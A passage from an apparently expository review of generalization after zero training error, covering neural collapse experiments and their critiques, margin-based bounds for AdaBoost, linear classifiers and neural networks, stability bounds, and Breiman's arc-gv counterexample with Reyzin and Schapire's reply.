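3. The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. The network's choice of label comes to match a simple rule, which is to pick the class with the nearest mean.

With three classes, the means point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and with four, to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The general shape is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. No arrangement spreads the classes wider. The sum of C unit vectors has a squared length of C plus C(C − 1) times the average cosine between two of them. A squared length can't be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/(C − 1). In the simplex, every pair has exactly that cosine, which for ten classes means an angle of 96.4 degrees.

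In the fully collapsed state, all training images have the same margin, so none is closer to a decision boundary than any other. If the class means have length m and the final layer's weights for each of the C classes have length w, the correct class has score wm and every other class has score −wm/(C − 1), so the margin over each of them is wm × C/(C − 1).

The last two changes follow from the first two if the final layer is a max-margin classifier. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on cross-entropy leads to such a classifier when the features are fixed. Papyan and colleagues proved that, on collapsed, evenly spread features, a max-margin classifier has weights aligned with the class means and assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean. The alignment they measured in real networks therefore partly supports Diaz-Rodriguez's hypothesis that the final layer should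 approach the max-margin solution after training error reaches zero.

### Test error at the start and end of the terminal phase

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks on seven image datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet), using three kinds of architecture (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet). They tried 25 learning rates for each pair of dataset and architecture, or 10 on ImageNet, and reported one network for each of the 21 pairs. The table gives each reported network's test error, in percent, at the start of the terminal phase and at the last epoch.

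| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.60 → 0.44 | 0.68 → 0.29 | 0.35 → 0.30 |
| FashionMNIST | 7.08 → 6.69 | 6.71 → 6.36 | 5.82 → 5.65 |
| SVHN | 6.18 → 5.47 | 5.36 → 4.30 | 4.13 → 4.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.15 → 11.35 | 11.28 → 10.56 | 8.86 → 8.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.97 → 36.15 | 33.81 → 33.79 | 22.81 → 23.44 |
| STL-10 | 34.85 → 32.00 | 30.01 → 29.76 | 32.21 → 29.19 |
| ImageNet | 52.74 → 49.88 | 34.59 → 35.55 | 34.96 → 37.62 |

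Test error fell in 18 of the 21 pairs. The median improvement was 0.35 percentage points and the mean was 0.50, though the mean drops to 0.24 without STL-10. Test error rose for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for both ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet, the largest and most varied dataset, where DenseNet's error increased by 2.7 points.

Eighteen out of 21 is a consistent pattern, and the experiment covers a wider range of networks than any other described so far. But three features of its design make it hard to attribute the gains to training past zero error.

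"Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training" starts its terminal phase slightly before zero training error, when a network may still misclassify up to 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or about 2,400 of the 600,000 ImageNet images used. Part of the later improvement in test error may come from fitting these images, although fitting the mislabelled ones is more likely to raise test error.

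The two tenfold cuts in the learning rate came a third and two thirds of the way through the 350 epochs, or halfway and three quarters of the way through the 300 epochs on ImageNet. In Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 run, described earlier, such a cut sharply lowered test error. If a network reaches 99.9% training accuracy before a cut, the effect of the cut counts towards its terminal-phase gain. A run with a constant learning rate would have separated the effect of the cut from that of continued training.

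The most serious problem is how the networks were selected. For each pair, Papyan and colleagues reported the learning rate with the lowest test error at the last epoch, and they used that same error as the end point of the comparison. Suppose that ten learning rates were equally good, that training in the terminal phase made no difference, and that each measured error varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The lowest of the ten final errors would then be about 0.3 points below average. If the chance variation at the start and end of the phase were independent, the table would show a gain of 0.3 points where none existed, close to the reported median. In real runs, a network whose error is low by chance early on usually still has a low error later, so the bias is probably smaller. It could still account for some of the small gains, though hardly for the three-point gains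 on STL-10.

The margin theorems also do not cover their networks, which use batch normalisation and have weight decay that keeps the weights from growing without limit. Weight decay need not reduce the margin, however. Lyu and Li cite a proof by Wei and co-workers that, for homogeneous networks, the weights that minimise the penalised loss approach the max-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. The margin in these networks may therefore grow as much because of the penalty as because of the implicit bias of gradient descent.

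Robustness also improved. Using 100 test images for each pair, Papyan and colleagues measured how large a change, relative to the size of the image, was needed to alter the predicted label. This measure rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch. The mean is about ten times the median, which suggests that most pairs gained a little and a few gained far more.

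### How well the collapse replicates

The collapse of the training features is easier to reproduce than the gains in test error. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, repeated the measurements on five of the datasets and found this collapse in many settings. In some settings, such as VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the variation within classes shrank but did not become negligible.

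Newer work finds that this geometry can deteriorate after it forms. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) trained five small networks on MNIST from different random starting weights, switching from cross-entropy to squared error at epoch 200. All five collapsed, but the spacing of the class means and their alignment with the final layer later got worse. This may not hold for networks trained on cross-entropy alone.

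*Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) measured the class connectome, a map of the connections between a network's units based on an idea from brain imaging. As the features of a class contracted, its connectomes became more variable, and the average connectomes of different classes moved further apart. The number of class-selective dead units also rose sharply in the terminal phase.

### From collapse to margins

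Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, tried to turn these observations into an explanation of the falling test error. They work with a simplified model in which training can move the features of each image freely, as if the earlier layers could produce any features at all. In this model, when the cross-entropy goes to zero, the smallest margin between any two classes goes to infinity. They then prove a bound on test error that adds up, over all pairs of classes, terms of the form

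complexity of the family of networks / margin between the two classes

together with smaller terms. The training error also appears in the bound, but it is already zero. As training goes on, the margins grow and the bound tightens. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show the smallest margin rising as the loss approaches zero.

However, this margin is not normalised, so it can grow with the scale of the weights alone. The bound seems to improve only if the complexity in the numerator is held fixed. If the final layer's weights double, the margin doubles, but a family of networks large enough to include them is also twice as complex by the measure that Gao and colleagues use, so the ratio does not change. The argument works only if the margin grows faster than the weights do. Lyu and Li's theorem provides this for homogeneous networks, but it does not follow from the simplified model.

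Their experiments are also evidence against a close link between collapse and test error. They fixed the final layer in the simplex shape before training, so that the features would have to collapse onto it, and trained each network ten times, each time assigning the classes to its corners in a different random order. In ten more runs they rotated the whole shape. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy and almost zero loss, but their test accuracy varied widely.

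Gao and colleagues suggest that some arrangements suit the data better, for instance by putting cats nearer to dogs than to trucks. They used the same random seed in every run to exclude other sources of chance. However, a different final layer changes every later step of training, much as a different seed would, so the variation may partly be the ordinary difference between runs. In either case, networks with the same collapsed geometry and the same training error can have quite different test errors.

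### Collapse on training images only

Hui and colleagues object that collapse concerns the training images, while test error depends on new ones. They distinguish two ways test images could collapse. In strong test collapse, every new image would land on the mean of its most probable class. This cannot happen in general, because the definition applies to training sets of any size, so even a network trained on ten images would have to contain a perfect classifier. In weak test collapse, which is possible in principle, each new image would land on one of the class means but not necessarily the right one.

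Neither occurred in their experiments, where test images failed to collapse for every combination of dataset and architecture. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the variation within classes, divided by the variation between them, appeared to go to zero on the training images but levelled off well above zero on the test images. After the training images of a class have gathered at one point, its test images still form a cloud around that point, and the test errors are the images that fall on the wrong side of a boundary. Equal margins on the training images do not determine the size of the cloud.

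Hui and colleagues also report cases where more collapse went with worse results. When they trained networks on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the networks trained on fewer images collapsed more on the training set and less on the test set. But this compares training sets of different sizes, and more data lowers test error, so it gives little evidence on whether further training on the same data helps. They also acknowledge that they stopped each run at a small positive loss, and that with unlimited training they would expect complete collapse on the training set at every size.

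They also tested how well a network can be reused for a new task. They trained a network to separate CIFAR-10's animals from its vehicles, saved copies at different stages, and then retrained each copy to recognise the eight individual classes. The copies that had collapsed more did worse, and the same happened with digits grouped into odd and even. This makes sense because a network that maps every animal to one point has lost the information that distinguishes a cat from a frog. Continued training can therefore make the features less useful for other tasks, but these experiments measure error only on the new task, not the original one.

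Experiments that change the amount of collapse directly are more informative about cause. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, added a term to the training loss that works against the clustering of features. On CIFAR-10, this made the clustering measure much worse than in an ordinary run but did not reduce validation accuracy. They report that networks pushed towards collapse and networks kept away from it generalise equally well. In their experiments, generalisation depended on the flatness of the loss, meaning how little the training loss changes when the weights change slightly, and pushing networks away from flat solutions delayed the improvement on new data. They also proved that, under standard assumptions, collapse produces flatness, so the two would often appear together in ordinary training even if collapse itself contributed nothing.

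*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) makes a similar comparison, using a new geometric measure it proposes of how well a network generalises. The measure followed nearly the same path in a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 and in one trained with a penalty on collapse. This is weaker evidence than Han and colleagues' result, because the measure is a stand-in for test error and the network with the penalty trained on 40,000 images, while the other trained on 50,000.

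Collapse and low test error can also have a common cause. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that, if the classes in the data are well separated, a two-stage form of gradient flow produces both an approximate collapse of the training features and a test error that shrinks as the number of training images grows. The proof depends on this separation. On data without it, the training features can collapse just as completely while the test error stays high, as happens when a large network memorises random labels.

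## Why a larger margin should mean fewer test errors

Researchers first tried to explain why test error can keep falling after training error reaches zero by studying boosting, which combines many simple classifiers into one weighted vote. They proved an upper bound on the vote's test error that gets smaller as its margins on the training examples grow and doesn't depend on how many classifiers vote. Similar bounds exist for linear classifiers and neural networks. These bounds support the premise that larger margins go with lower test error, but they are far too loose to predict the test error of a particular classifier.

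### How AdaBoost works

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's AdaBoost is the best-known boosting algorithm. It builds its vote from base classifiers, which can be as simple as a decision tree that reaches a label through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. AdaBoost keeps a weight for every training example, and the weights are equal at the start and always add up to one. With two classes, each round goes as follows:

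1. A base learning algorithm looks for a classifier with a low weighted error ε, the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
2. AdaBoost gives this classifier α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε) votes, so a classifier that does no better than a coin toss gets none.
3. It multiplies the weight of every misclassified example by exp(α) and every other weight by exp(−α), then rescales the weights to add up to one.

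Suppose there are ten training examples and the first base classifier gets three of them wrong. Its weighted error is 0.3, so it gets 0.42 votes. The three misclassified examples then weigh 0.167 each and the other seven weigh 0.071 each. The three now make up half the total weight, so the same classifier would do no better than chance in the next round. The base learner has to find a different one.

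These steps also minimise a surrogate loss. Each base classifier outputs +1 or −1, and the score is the sum of these outputs multiplied by their votes. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare set AdaBoost up as coordinate descent on the exponential loss, which means that each step changes the votes of one base classifier and leaves all the others alone. An example's weight is proportional to exp(−margin), the same factor that makes the closest examples dominate the gradient of a linear classifier. Adding α votes for a classifier with weighted error ε multiplies the average loss by

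(1 − ε) × exp(−α) + ε × exp(α)

AdaBoost chooses the α that minimizes this factor, which then equals 2√(ε(1 − ε)). With a weighted error of 0.3 in every round, the average loss is multiplied by 0.917 each time and falls below 0.001 after 80 rounds. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so by then the classifier can't make any mistakes on a training set of 1,000 examples. The loss is still positive, though, and AdaBoost can keep adding voters.

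### A thousand trees on the letter dataset

In *Boosting the Margin* (1998), Schapire, Freund and colleagues ran AdaBoost on a dataset of the 26 letters of the alphabet, using the C4.5 algorithm to build the trees. A single tree misclassified 13.8% of the test examples. The boosted vote had zero training error after five trees, but its test error kept falling.

| Trees | Training error | Test error | Training examples with margin below 0.5 | Smallest training margin |
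|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 8.4% | 7.7% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0% | 3.3% | 0% | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 3.1% | 0% | 0.55 |

The margin in this table is the share of the votes for the correct letter minus the share for the most popular wrong letter. If 80% of the votes go to the correct letter and 20% to one wrong letter, the margin is 0.6. The margin always lies between −1 and 1, and it is normalised by the total number of votes instead of the Euclidean length used for gradient descent.

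The final vote contained more than two million tree nodes. Test error fell by 5.3 points while training error stayed at zero, although Freund and Schapire's earlier analysis had predicted that test error would eventually rise as the number of base classifiers grew. The drop was far larger than in most of the neural-network experiments described so far. Nearly all of it came by the hundredth tree, while the smallest margin rose from 0.14 to 0.52. Over the next 900 trees, the margin and the test error both changed very little. This is what one would expect if larger margins reduce test error, but a single run can't show that they do.

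A comparison with bagging also suggests that larger margins reduce test error. Bagging trains each tree on a random sample of the training set and gives every tree an equal vote. A thousand bagged trees had a test error of 6.6%, about twice that of boosting, although both methods had a training accuracy of at least 99%. With bagging, as many as half the training examples had the largest possible margin of 1, but far more examples had margins close to zero than with boosting. Boosting raised the smallest margins and lowered some of the largest. Schapire and colleagues caution that the two methods can produce trees of very different sizes, which also affects test error.

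### The voting margin theorem

Choose any threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose the training set has n examples, drawn independently from the same population as the test examples, and the base learner can choose from H different classifiers. In the form given by Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, the theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every weighted vote satisfies

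test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at or below the threshold + c × √(ln n × ln H / (n × threshold²) + ln(e/δ)/n)

where c is a constant and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. H counts the classifiers that the base learner could have picked, not the ones that it did pick. The number of voters does not appear, so a vote of a thousand trees gets the same guarantee as a vote of five trees with the same margins.

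The main part of the second term is proportional to 1 divided by the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore cuts it fivefold, but any training example with a margin between 0.1 and 0.5 now adds to the first term. On the letter dataset, a threshold of 0.5 costs 7.7 percentage points after five trees and nothing after a hundred. The guarantee improves between those two points even though the training error is zero at both. (The letter dataset has 26 classes, and Schapire and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for that case too.)

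### Replacing a large vote with a small sample

The proof uses the fact that a vote with wide margins barely changes if we keep only a small random sample of its voters. Suppose 80% of the votes on some example go to the right label. If we draw 100 voters at random, each with a chance proportional to its votes, and count them equally, the chance that the right label doesn't get a majority is less than one in ten million. If the right label has only 51% of the votes, that chance is about 46%.

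Let k be the number of voters in the sample. The argument then has four steps:

1. On any example, the margin of the sampled vote equals the margin of the full vote on average. The chance that it is too high by more than half the threshold is at most exp(−k × threshold²/8), and so is the chance that it is too low by that much.
2. If the full vote gets a new example wrong, its margin there is zero or less, so the sampled vote will almost always have a margin below half the threshold. The test error of the full vote is therefore at most the share of new examples on which the sampled vote has such a small margin, plus the small chance from step 1.
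3. There are at most H^k possible sampled votes. For any one of them, the share of small margins on the training set is close to the share in the population, just as an opinion poll is close to the result of an election. Even the worst of the H^k cases is off by only about √(k × ln H/(2n)).
4. On the training set, the sampled vote has a margin below half the threshold only where the full vote has a margin below the threshold, apart from the same small chance.

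Adding these up gives

test error ≤ share of training examples at or below the threshold + 2 × exp(−k × threshold²/8) + √(k × ln H/(2n))

A larger sample makes the exponential term smaller and the last term larger. To balance them, Schapire and colleagues use a sample of size k = 4 × ln(n/ln H)/threshold². This size depends on the threshold but not on the number of trees in the original vote, so that number does not appear in the bound.

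The next table gives the combined size of the last two terms for a million possible base classifiers and a guarantee that holds with 99% probability. It includes some small logarithmic terms missing from the formula above.

| Training examples | Threshold | Voters in the sample | Added to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.1 | 2,911 | 106 points |
| 20,000 | 0.5 | 116 | 25 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 4,476 | 18 points |
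| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 179 | 4 points |

With 20,000 examples, the guarantee rules out no error rate at a threshold of 0.1, and at 0.5 it allows an error of 25% even if every training margin is above the threshold. The guarantee is much weaker for real trees. The trees in the letter experiment averaged more than 2,000 nodes. Even with only two options per node, there would be 2^2000 possible trees, and the second term would be more than 200% at a threshold of 0.5.

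Schapire and colleagues say their bounds are too loose for practical quantitative predictions, calling those predictions "greatly over pessimistic". They offer the theorem as a qualitative explanation for the shape of the curves. But a loose upper bound can fall while the test error rises, so the theorem does not contradict Breiman's counterexample, in which larger margins came with a higher test error.

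### Averaging alone does not explain the gain

Schapire and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that voting smooths out the mistakes of individual classifiers, much as averaging several measurements reduces noise. They give an example in which a vote reaches zero training error but learns nothing. The base classifiers are two constant classifiers and others that each give one label at a single point and the opposite label everywhere else.

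A vote can fit any training set by including two classifiers for each example. One gives the correct label at that example and the opposite label everywhere else, and the other gives the example's label everywhere. The votes add up to 2 in favour of the correct label on each training example, but they cancel exactly on any new point, so they give no information about its label.

There are 2n voters, so every training margin is 2/(2n), or 1/n, which is 0.001 with 1,000 examples. Nothing in the training error indicates this failure, but the tiny margins are a warning sign, because the theorem guarantees nothing useful at such a low threshold.

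Other experiments also suggest that smoothing is not the whole explanation. Statisticians sometimes divide a classifier's error into bias, the part that would remain after averaging classifiers trained on many training sets, and variance, the part that comes from the particular training set. On an artificial dataset called ringnorm, boosting very small trees lowered the error from 40.6% to 12.2%, while the variance rose by both definitions that Schapire and colleagues tried. They did not check whether the rise was statistically significant, but the improvement clearly did not come from lower variance.

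### Why boosting raises the smallest margins

Schapire and colleagues also proved that AdaBoost increases margins. If an example has a normalised margin at or below the threshold, then exp(threshold × total votes − unnormalised margin) is at least 1. Averaging over the training set gives

share of examples at or below the threshold ≤ exp(threshold × total votes) × average exponential loss

This is the earlier argument about scale, with the total number of votes as the size of the weights. Putting in AdaBoost's votes and losses, the share of examples at or below the threshold shrinks in each round by a factor of at least

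2 × √(ε^(1 − threshold) × (1 − ε)^(1 + threshold))

With a weighted error of 0.3 in every round, the factor is 0.917 for a threshold of zero and 0.956 for a threshold of 0.1. For 10,000 training examples, the formula guarantees zero training error after 106 rounds and margins all above 0.1 after 206 rounds. The 100 rounds in between cannot lower the training error, which is already zero, but they improve the guarantee on the margins.

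The edge is one half minus the weighted error, or 0.2 in this example. If the edge never drops below some positive value, the share of examples with margins at or below any threshold smaller than that value falls exponentially with the number of rounds. In practice, the weighted errors tend to rise as AdaBoost concentrates on harder examples, and they may approach one half, in which case the theorem guarantees much less. With stumps, which are trees with a single split, boosting did not achieve large margins on the letter dataset or on two others. Schapire and colleagues suggest that this did little harm because stumps are so much simpler than full trees.

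### Sharper bounds for boosting

If every training margin is above the threshold, the square root in the voting theorem is unnecessary. Breiman showed in 1999 that the main term is then ln n × ln H/(n × threshold²), so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts it 25-fold instead of fivefold. Larsen and Schalburg improved the logarithmic factors enough to match a known lower bound, apart from a constant factor and some extreme sample sizes. The lower bound means that for some populations, some vote with those margins has a test error about that high, so no guarantee based on margins alone can be much better for every population.

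Most kinds of tree can split on any value of a continuous feature, so there are infinitely many possible base classifiers. For such cases, the theorems replace ln H with the VC dimension, V, which is the largest number of points that the base classifiers can label in every possible way. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, used this to settle AdaBoost's worst-case test error up to constant factors:

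V × ln(n × edge²/V) / (n × edge²) + ln(1/δ)/n

The proof combines AdaBoost's margin guarantee with a new margin bound. The idea for proving the new bound came from exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5. If the edge never drops below a fixed value γ, every training margin exceeds γ/2 after (ln n)/γ² rounds, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and γ = 0.2, this takes about 230 rounds.

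The number of rounds does not appear in the final formula, so further boosting does not by itself change the guarantee. The theorem therefore explains why thousands of extra trees need not cause overfitting, but any further fall in test error after the margins have grown would have to come from something the worst-case analysis leaves out.

### Linear classifiers: radius over margin

For a linear classifier, the size of the inputs matters as well as the normalised margin. If we multiply every feature by ten, all distances grow tenfold but the classification problem stays the same. The relevant quantity is therefore R/γ, where γ is the margin and R is the radius of a ball around the origin that contains all the inputs.

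A short calculation shows why this ratio limits what a classifier can fit. Suppose that linear classifiers with margin γ can label k points in every possible way. For each choice of labels, there is then a weight vector of length 1 that gives every point a margin of at least γ. Adding up these k margins shows that the sum of the points, each multiplied by its label, has a length of at least kγ. But if we choose the labels by coin tosses, the squared length of this sum is at most kR² on average, because the cross terms cancel. So k²γ² cannot exceed kR², which gives

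k ≤ (R/γ)²

This limit does not depend on the number of features. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives a similar limit on the VC dimension, which is at most one more than the smaller of the number of features and 4R²/γ². With a million features, a radius of 1 and a margin of 0.1, the limit is 401 instead of about a million. This is how support vector machines can work in spaces with far more features than training examples.

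To turn this into a bound on test error, one has to allow for the fact that the margin comes from the same training set that produced the classifier. Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor did this in 1999, and later work removed most of their logarithms. If every training margin is at least γ, the main term, apart from a constant and a logarithm, is

(R/γ)²/n

If some examples have smaller margins, the bound adds their share of the training set, and its main term becomes roughly the square root of this expression, as in the voting theorem. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, determined the trade-off up to a constant factor.

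In one example from the section on linear classifiers, a single step of gradient descent raised the normalised minimum margin from 0.5 to 1.22, which cuts (R/γ)² by a factor of about six. In the less balanced example, 1,100 times as many steps raised the margin from 0.960 to 0.980, which cuts (R/γ)² by only 4%. If the bound is a guide to test error, most of the benefit of further training should come early.

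A boosted vote is also a linear classifier, with the outputs of the base classifiers as its features. Each output is +1 or −1, so with a million possible base classifiers, every input has a Euclidean length of 1,000, and the linear bound would be very loose. The voting theorem instead measures the inputs by their largest absolute feature value, which is always 1, and the weights by their sum. The number of base classifiers then affects the bound only through ln H, which is about 14 for a million classifiers.

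### Neural networks

A network's score can change quickly as its input changes, and this has to go into the normalisation. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, measured this with the product of the spectral norms of the layers. A layer's spectral norm is the most by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. They multiplied this product by a correction that depends on the remaining structure of the weights, and called the result the spectral complexity. Leaving out logarithms and the term for the failure probability, their bound is

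test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at or below γ + (typical input length × spectral complexity)/(γ × √n)

For any fixed γ, this bound has the same form as the linear bound, with the spectral complexity accounting for the effect of many layers. It does not explicitly depend on the number of classes, and the number of units appears only inside a logarithm.

The margin must be normalised because, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out, rescaling the weights can increase the raw margin without limit, which would make a bound based on it invalid.

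Lyu and Li's theorem uses a different measure of size: the length of the vector of all the weights, raised to the power L, the number of layers. The product of the spectral norms is at most that measure divided by L^(L/2). For a four-layer network, the margin divided by the product of the spectral norms is therefore at least 16 times Lyu and Li's normalised margin, and this lower limit rises as their margin grows during training. But the correction factor can also change, so the bound on test error doesn't necessarily improve.

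Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky compared margins in AlexNet, trained with a constant step size and no weight decay or normalisation. On CIFAR-10, the raw margins were similar whether the labels were real or random. After the margins were divided by the spectral complexity, they were clearly smaller with random labels, as the theory predicts. These margins were far larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, which is a harder dataset. But they were about as small on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10 with random labels, although a network can learn something useful from CIFAR-100 and nothing from random labels. The measure is therefore better for broad comparisons than for ranking every case.

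The product of the spectral norms also kept growing during training after the gap between test and training error had levelled off. Dividing by the margin removed this growth, and the distribution of normalised margins stabilised while the weights kept growing. This again fits a test error that stops rising better than one that keeps falling. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky used the bound to compare networks, not to predict any one network's error. They left open whether ordinary training finds large margins, a question Lyu and Li later partly answered.

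### Good test error before the margin reaches its maximum

Gradient descent approaches the max-margin separator only logarithmically, so a guarantee that depends on getting close to it could require a very large number of steps. Shamir (2020) showed in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* that gradient descent doesn't need to get that close, because a fairly large margin on most of the examples is enough.

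Suppose that all inputs have length at most 1 and that some linear classifier separates the entire population with a normalised margin of at least γ. Shamir first studied gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the exponential loss. After training time T, at least half of γ/2 is available as a margin on all but a share 1/√(γ²T) of the training examples. With γ = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000, this means a margin of at least 0.025 on 99% of them. Combining such results with a standard margin bound, he proved that the test error is at most about

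1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n)

apart from constants and logarithms, and that nearly the same holds for ordinary gradient descent after T steps. For γ = 0.1 and 100,000 examples, this expression falls from 0.101 at 1,000 steps to 0.002 at 100,000 steps, and it can never go below 0.001.

Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, reached a similar result without using the trained classifier's margins. They used algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained weights change if we remove one example from the training set. If removing an example hardly changes the weights, the classifier does about as well on that example as one that never saw it, so the training loss is close to the loss on new data.

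To bound the change, compare a training run on all n examples with a run that leaves one out:

1. The examples that the two runs share cannot push the weights further apart, because the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough.
2. The missing example adds at most (step size/n) × (slope of its loss) to the distance in each step.
3. The slope of the logistic loss is never larger than the loss itself.

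Averaged over the choice of missing example, the distance after T steps is therefore at most

(step size/n) × (sum of the training losses over all steps)

On separable data this sum grows very slowly, because the training loss falls roughly like 1/t. If the loss were exactly 1/t, the sum would be 7.5 after a thousand steps and 14.4 after a million. If the loss stayed at 0.1, the sum would grow from 100 to 100,000 over the same range. A falling training loss thus keeps the classifier stable, so fitting the training set largely stops conflicting with doing well on new data.

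For the logistic loss, the expected test loss is at most a constant times

(log T)²/(γ²T) + (log T)²/(γ²n)

A misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2, so this bound on the test loss also limits the test error. The squared logarithm in the bound keeps growing with the number of steps, which agrees with Soudry and colleagues' finding that test loss eventually rises, but the rise matters only after an enormous number of steps.

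The margin γ in this bound is a property of the population, and the trained classifier need not achieve a margin close to γ. This weakens the case that growing margins cause test error to fall. A linear classifier can improve on new data because its training loss is falling and its weights don't depend much on any single example, while its margins grow as a side effect of the same process.

The two explanations differ more clearly for losses with polynomial tails. If the loss falls like 1/margin³, Schliserman and Koren's guarantee after n steps, where n is the number of training examples, shrinks like n^(−0.6). The standard margin bound for the direction that gradient descent eventually reaches shrinks only like n^(−0.5). With a million training examples, and ignoring constants, their guarantee is 0.00025 and the margin bound is 0.001. Their guarantee is best at about n steps and gets worse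 afterwards, so stopping early can help with such a loss even on separable data.

Shamir's bound and the stability bound for the logistic loss both stop improving after about n steps, so neither predicts a gain from training indefinitely. In Shamir's setting, the training loss after T steps is at most 1/(γ²T), which guarantees zero training error only after about n/γ² steps, or 100n steps if γ is 0.1. Real classifiers often reach zero training error much earlier than that, so part of the improvement the bounds predict can come after that point.

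## Evidence against the margin explanation

Theorems and experiments show that margins keep growing after training error reaches zero in boosted votes, linear classifiers and many networks. Showing that larger margins go with lower test error is harder, and showing that they cause it is harder still. Leo Breiman tested the causal claim for boosting in the late 1990s by enlarging the margins by other means, and the test error rose.

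### Breiman's arc-gv

*Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (Breiman, 1999) treats boosting as a game in which one player weights the training examples and the other chooses a weighted vote of base classifiers. A base classifier's advantage is the weighted share of examples it gets right minus the weighted share it gets wrong. For any weighting of the examples, the weighted average of a vote's margins equals the average advantage of its base classifiers, weighted by their votes, so the vote's smallest margin can't exceed the best base classifier's advantage. If the two are equal under some weighting, no other vote has a larger smallest margin.

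His algorithm, arc-gv, follows the same steps as AdaBoost but gives each new classifier a different number of votes:

votes = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε) − ½ ln((1 + m)/(1 − m))

Here ε is the new classifier's weighted error and m is the smallest margin of the vote so far. If ε is 0.3, AdaBoost gives the new classifier 0.42 votes whatever m is. Arc-gv gives it 0.22 votes if m is 0.2, and none if m is 0.4, which equals the new classifier's advantage. If the base classifiers are good enough, arc-gv's smallest margin converges to the largest possible value, while AdaBoost's may not.

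Breiman ran AdaBoost and arc-gv for 100 rounds each, using decision trees that he pruned to a fixed number of leaves (the end points where a tree assigns a label). With 16 leaves per tree, arc-gv had larger margins than AdaBoost across the whole margin distribution, but its test error was higher on almost every dataset. He concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete".

### Did arc-gv use more complex trees?

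The voting margin theorem depends on the number of possible base classifiers as well as on the margins. Breiman tried to hold that number constant by fixing the number of leaves in each tree. Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated his experiment on five datasets with ten random splits of each and found that trees with equal numbers of leaves could still differ in depth. They ran 500 rounds because the margins did not clearly differ after 100. In the table, each cell gives arc-gv's value and then AdaBoost's.

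| Dataset | Test error | Smallest margin | Tree depth | Test minus training error of single trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3.04% / 2.46% | 0.64 / 0.61 | 9.71 / 7.86 | 4.1 / 3.5 points |
| Ionosphere | 7.69% / 3.46% | 0.97 / 0.77 | 8.89 / 7.23 | 9.9 / 8.9 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.76% / 0.96% | 0.95 / 0.88 | 7.47 / 7.41 | 2.0 / 1.9 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.38% / 2.04% | 0.53 / 0.49 | 7.39 / 6.70 | 4.1 / 3.7 |
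| Splice | 3.45% / 3.18% | 0.46 / 0.42 | 7.12 / 6.67 | 4.7 / 4.3 |

Arc-gv had a larger minimum margin than AdaBoost and higher test error on all five datasets, as Breiman had found. It also built deeper trees, which ask a longer series of questions before assigning a label and so can fit smaller groups of examples. Reyzin and Schapire argue that arc-gv achieved its larger margins by using more complex base classifiers, which loosen the theorem's bound on test error. Their direct evidence is in the last column, where arc-gv's individual trees lost more accuracy between the training and test sets.

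This reply removes the contradiction, but it relies on small differences. The extra loss of accuracy per tree is between 0.1 and 1 point. On the digits 1 and 7, the two algorithms' trees had almost the same depth and loss of accuracy, yet arc-gv's test error was nearly twice AdaBoost's. Depth also has a limited effect on the bound. A tree with 16 leaves can have about 9.7 million shapes, so the choice of shape adds at most about 16 to the logarithm in the theorem, whereas choosing among a hundred questions at each of the tree's 15 splits would add 69.

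They then replaced the trees with stumps, which all have the same complexity. They ran 100 rounds and averaged over 100 trials.

| Dataset | Test error, arc-gv / AdaBoost | Smallest margin | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.15% / 4.29% | −0.01 / −0.06 | 0.07 / 0.27 |
| Ionosphere | 10.27% / 9.58% | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.09 / 0.20 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.12% / 1.10% | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.14 / 0.36 |
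| Digits 4 and 9 | 6.38% / 6.28% | −0.02 / −0.07 | 0.05 / 0.20 |
| Splice | 7.22% / 6.79% | −0.01 / −0.07 | 0.06 / 0.21 |

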